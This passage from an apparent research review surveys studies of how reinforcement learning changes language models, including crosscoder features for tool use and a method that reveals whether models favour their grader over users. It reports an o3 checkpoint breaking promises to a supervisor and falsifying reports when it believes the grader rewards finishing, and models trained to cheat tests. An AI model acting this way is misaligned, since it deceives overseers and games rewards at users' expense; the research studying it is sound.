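| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | not tested |

The experts rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst in both tests. This may be partly because the tests suited features better. The automated test used passages of only 250 tokens, and one passage in each pair came from a place where the feature was active. A change in strategy over a whole game is much harder to spot in a passage that short. The three successes for summaries are also hard to check, because the three examples printed in the paper have p-values between 0.65 and 0.75, which are far from significant.

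The results with people are little evidence that the feature groups help in general. Seven of 12 hypotheses came out ahead, but about half would do so by luck even if the hypotheses had no effect. A hypothesis about "spheres of sovereignty" raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about negotiating in foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several pairs of passages contained no example of the behaviour. These figures are very uncertain because the study collected only 277 responses across 18 hypotheses, or about 15 for each.

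### An early warning, and a habit that earned nothing

The features were more useful for comparing the two runs. The runs' rewards stayed similar until batch 9, but a classifier using 20 features could already tell their games apart reasonably well at batch 6. The chance that it would rank a random game from one run above a random game from the other was above 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

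Most of that signal came from a single feature, which tracked whether the agent correctly used the tool for ending a phase of the game. The successful run learned to use it, and the other didn't. Counting those tool calls might have given the same warning, but someone would have had to think of it. The classifier also needed games from both runs, and the researchers already knew how each had turned out. A team watching its first run would have had no successful run for comparison.

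Another pair of features revealed a stranger change late in the successful run. The agent sent more and more duplicate messages, which makes sense because each one earned a small reward, but it also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues think the habit spread from the rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one. The entries might instead have become more common just because they appeared in games with above-average returns, where the algorithm reinforces everything the agent does. The diary entries would have been hard to explain from the final agent alone. Knowing that both habits grew at about the same time at least suggests possible causes to investigate.

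The researchers also tested whether the hypotheses described good play by adding ten of them to the instructions of a model that had never trained on Diplomacy. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006, but that figure fits 20 games in each condition, and the paper describes ten. With ten games, the same averages and spreads give about 0.05.

None of this work examined the internal activity of the model that learned to play. Gemma's features describe the text that Qwen wrote, much as movement records in ForageWorld describe where an agent went. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that causes and model internals remain largely untested. The study shows that machines can take over much of the reading, but not how the agent chose its moves.

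### Which features did reinforcement learning add?

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (June 2026), Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues compared the small language model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools, such as a function that splits a list. They used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that represent the activity of two models using one list of features. In most of their crosscoders, they reserved some features for each model. One, for example, had 819 features for the tool-calling version alone, 819 for the original alone, and 6,554 shared by both.

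They then strengthened one of the features reserved for the trained model. If $h$ is the model's activity, $f$ is the feature's activity and $w$ is the direction in which the feature changes $h$, the altered activity is

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,f\,w$$

With $\alpha = 32$, this adds 31 copies of the feature's usual contribution. The share of responses that called a listed tool rose by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). A crosscoder without reserved features could produce a slightly larger gain of 70 points, but the researchers had to strengthen 33 features to get it.

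The feature responds mainly to the formatting around tool calls, and strengthening it doesn't necessarily make the model more sensible. In one of the paper's examples, the unaltered model asked the user for more details, while the altered model made up a request to split a list of numbers and called the right tool for it. The scoring counted this as a success because it checked only whether the model called one of the listed tools.

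The crosscoders may also describe the models inaccurately. Across 48 crosscoders, replacing the trained model's activity with the reconstructed version raised its rate of correct tool calls from 19% to an average of 50.1%, whereas an accurate reconstruction would have left the rate at 19%. Shportko and colleagues suggest that reconstruction removes noise, but even if it does, the reconstructed version behaves differently from the model they wanted to explain. The same procedure raised the rate from 0% to 6.8% in the original model, which had never produced the required format.

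Comparing the two models can suggest what reinforcement learning changed, which examining only the final model can't. But the reserved features don't prove that training created something new, because the researchers required each model to have its own set. When they removed this requirement, the features that mainly affected the trained model no longer formed a separate group. They also didn't check how often the original model would call tools with better instructions, so training may mostly have made it more likely to do something it could already do. The study covers one pair of models and one task, and the researchers measured the 65-point gain on 40 prompts and haven't retested it on a fresh sample.

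### What does the model think its grader wants?

A model that tries to do what its users want behaves just like one that tries to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the users want. This is the CoinRun problem again. Researchers could separate the two by telling the model that its grader wants something else, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed, in four steps:

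1. Write documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and someone else, such as the users, prefers the opposite. One set says that the grader likes single quotation marks in code and the users like double ones.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, and measure how often each uses single quotation marks.
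4. Compare the two rates.

The documents have to cover both preferences because the model may otherwise assume users want whatever the grader wants. Language models wrote about 4,600 documents for each of 24 fictional worlds, but researchers checked each world's description by hand.

If $r_1$ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it and $r_2$ is the rate when the grader rewards the opposite, the gap is

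$$\Delta = \log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The researchers tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method identified the right target in most tests, but on three of the four tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, not to a flaw in the method.

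They then tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3 without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the gaps changed much less. The rise was clear in simple Python problems but mixed in some more realistic programming tasks.

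The largest change involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. The table lists how often the model broke its promise and the gaps those rates imply.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

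A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Testing only the late checkpoint would have shown that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, but not that this dependence had grown during training. Testing that checkpoint without changing its beliefs about the grader might have missed both the dependence and its growth.

The trend could have other explanations. Later checkpoints might be better at absorbing the documents, or might reason for longer and so be more likely to remember them. The researchers checked these and several other possibilities and found that none adequately explained the results. Still, all four checkpoints come from a single run, and the results are weak evidence of how the released version of o3 behaves, since that model had safety training.

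Models trained to cheat on tests provide some independent support. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside Claude Fable 5, where probes could distinguish environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones. This distinction grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

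### Why do some traits spread?

Reward-seeking may spread because it helps with many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

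A much simpler model shows why this could happen. Suppose a share $p$ of the agent's attempts at a task show some trait. These attempts succeed at a rate $s_1$, and the others succeed at a rate $s_0$. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its successes, the new share $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

Suppose 10% of attempts involve thinking about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. The odds that an attempt involves such thinking then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after 20 rounds about 81% of attempts involve it.

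A trick that works in only one environment might be more effective there than thinking about the grader, so that its odds grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. If all 20 rounds are in that environment, the trick's odds grow more than 3,000-fold, while the odds of thinking about the grader grow only 38-fold. But if the 20 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments that each need a different trick, each trick gets only two rounds and its odds grow 2.25-fold. The odds of thinking about the grader still grow 38-fold, because it helps in every environment.

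An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly predicts that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. This is worrying because adding variety is also the standard remedy for failures like the one in CoinRun. Variety won't penalise reward-seeking if the grader rewards the intended behaviour in every environment. Both toy models simplify real training, where a trick learned in one environment may also help in another.

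Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stayed fairly stable during training, while the model changed how often it used each one. The simple model above also assumes this.

Selection can also make useful strategies disappear. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives conditions under which training discourages a correct strategy because it is difficult or works only in a narrow field. In the paper's simple model, a strategy that succeeds 50% of the time becomes rarer whenever the alternatives succeed 60% of the time, even if it can solve a few problems that they can't. Earlier checkpoints could show whether a language model lost the strategy or never had it, but someone who examined only the final checkpoint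 might be unable to tell.

Researchers may not need many checkpoints to follow these changes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied eight language models and seven training algorithms. It found that the most important component of the weight change accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning and changed roughly in a straight line. By extending that line from early checkpoints, the researchers could predict the final update and keep more than 96% of the reasoning performance with up to 2.5 times less training.

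If this holds widely, language models could be much easier to follow through training than game agents whose preferred actions change with every update. But behaviour can change abruptly even when the weights change steadily, because a model can switch actions as soon as one option's score overtakes another's. The study's predictions also covered reasoning performance, not traits such as honesty, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the late o3 checkpoint's broken promises from the early checkpoints.
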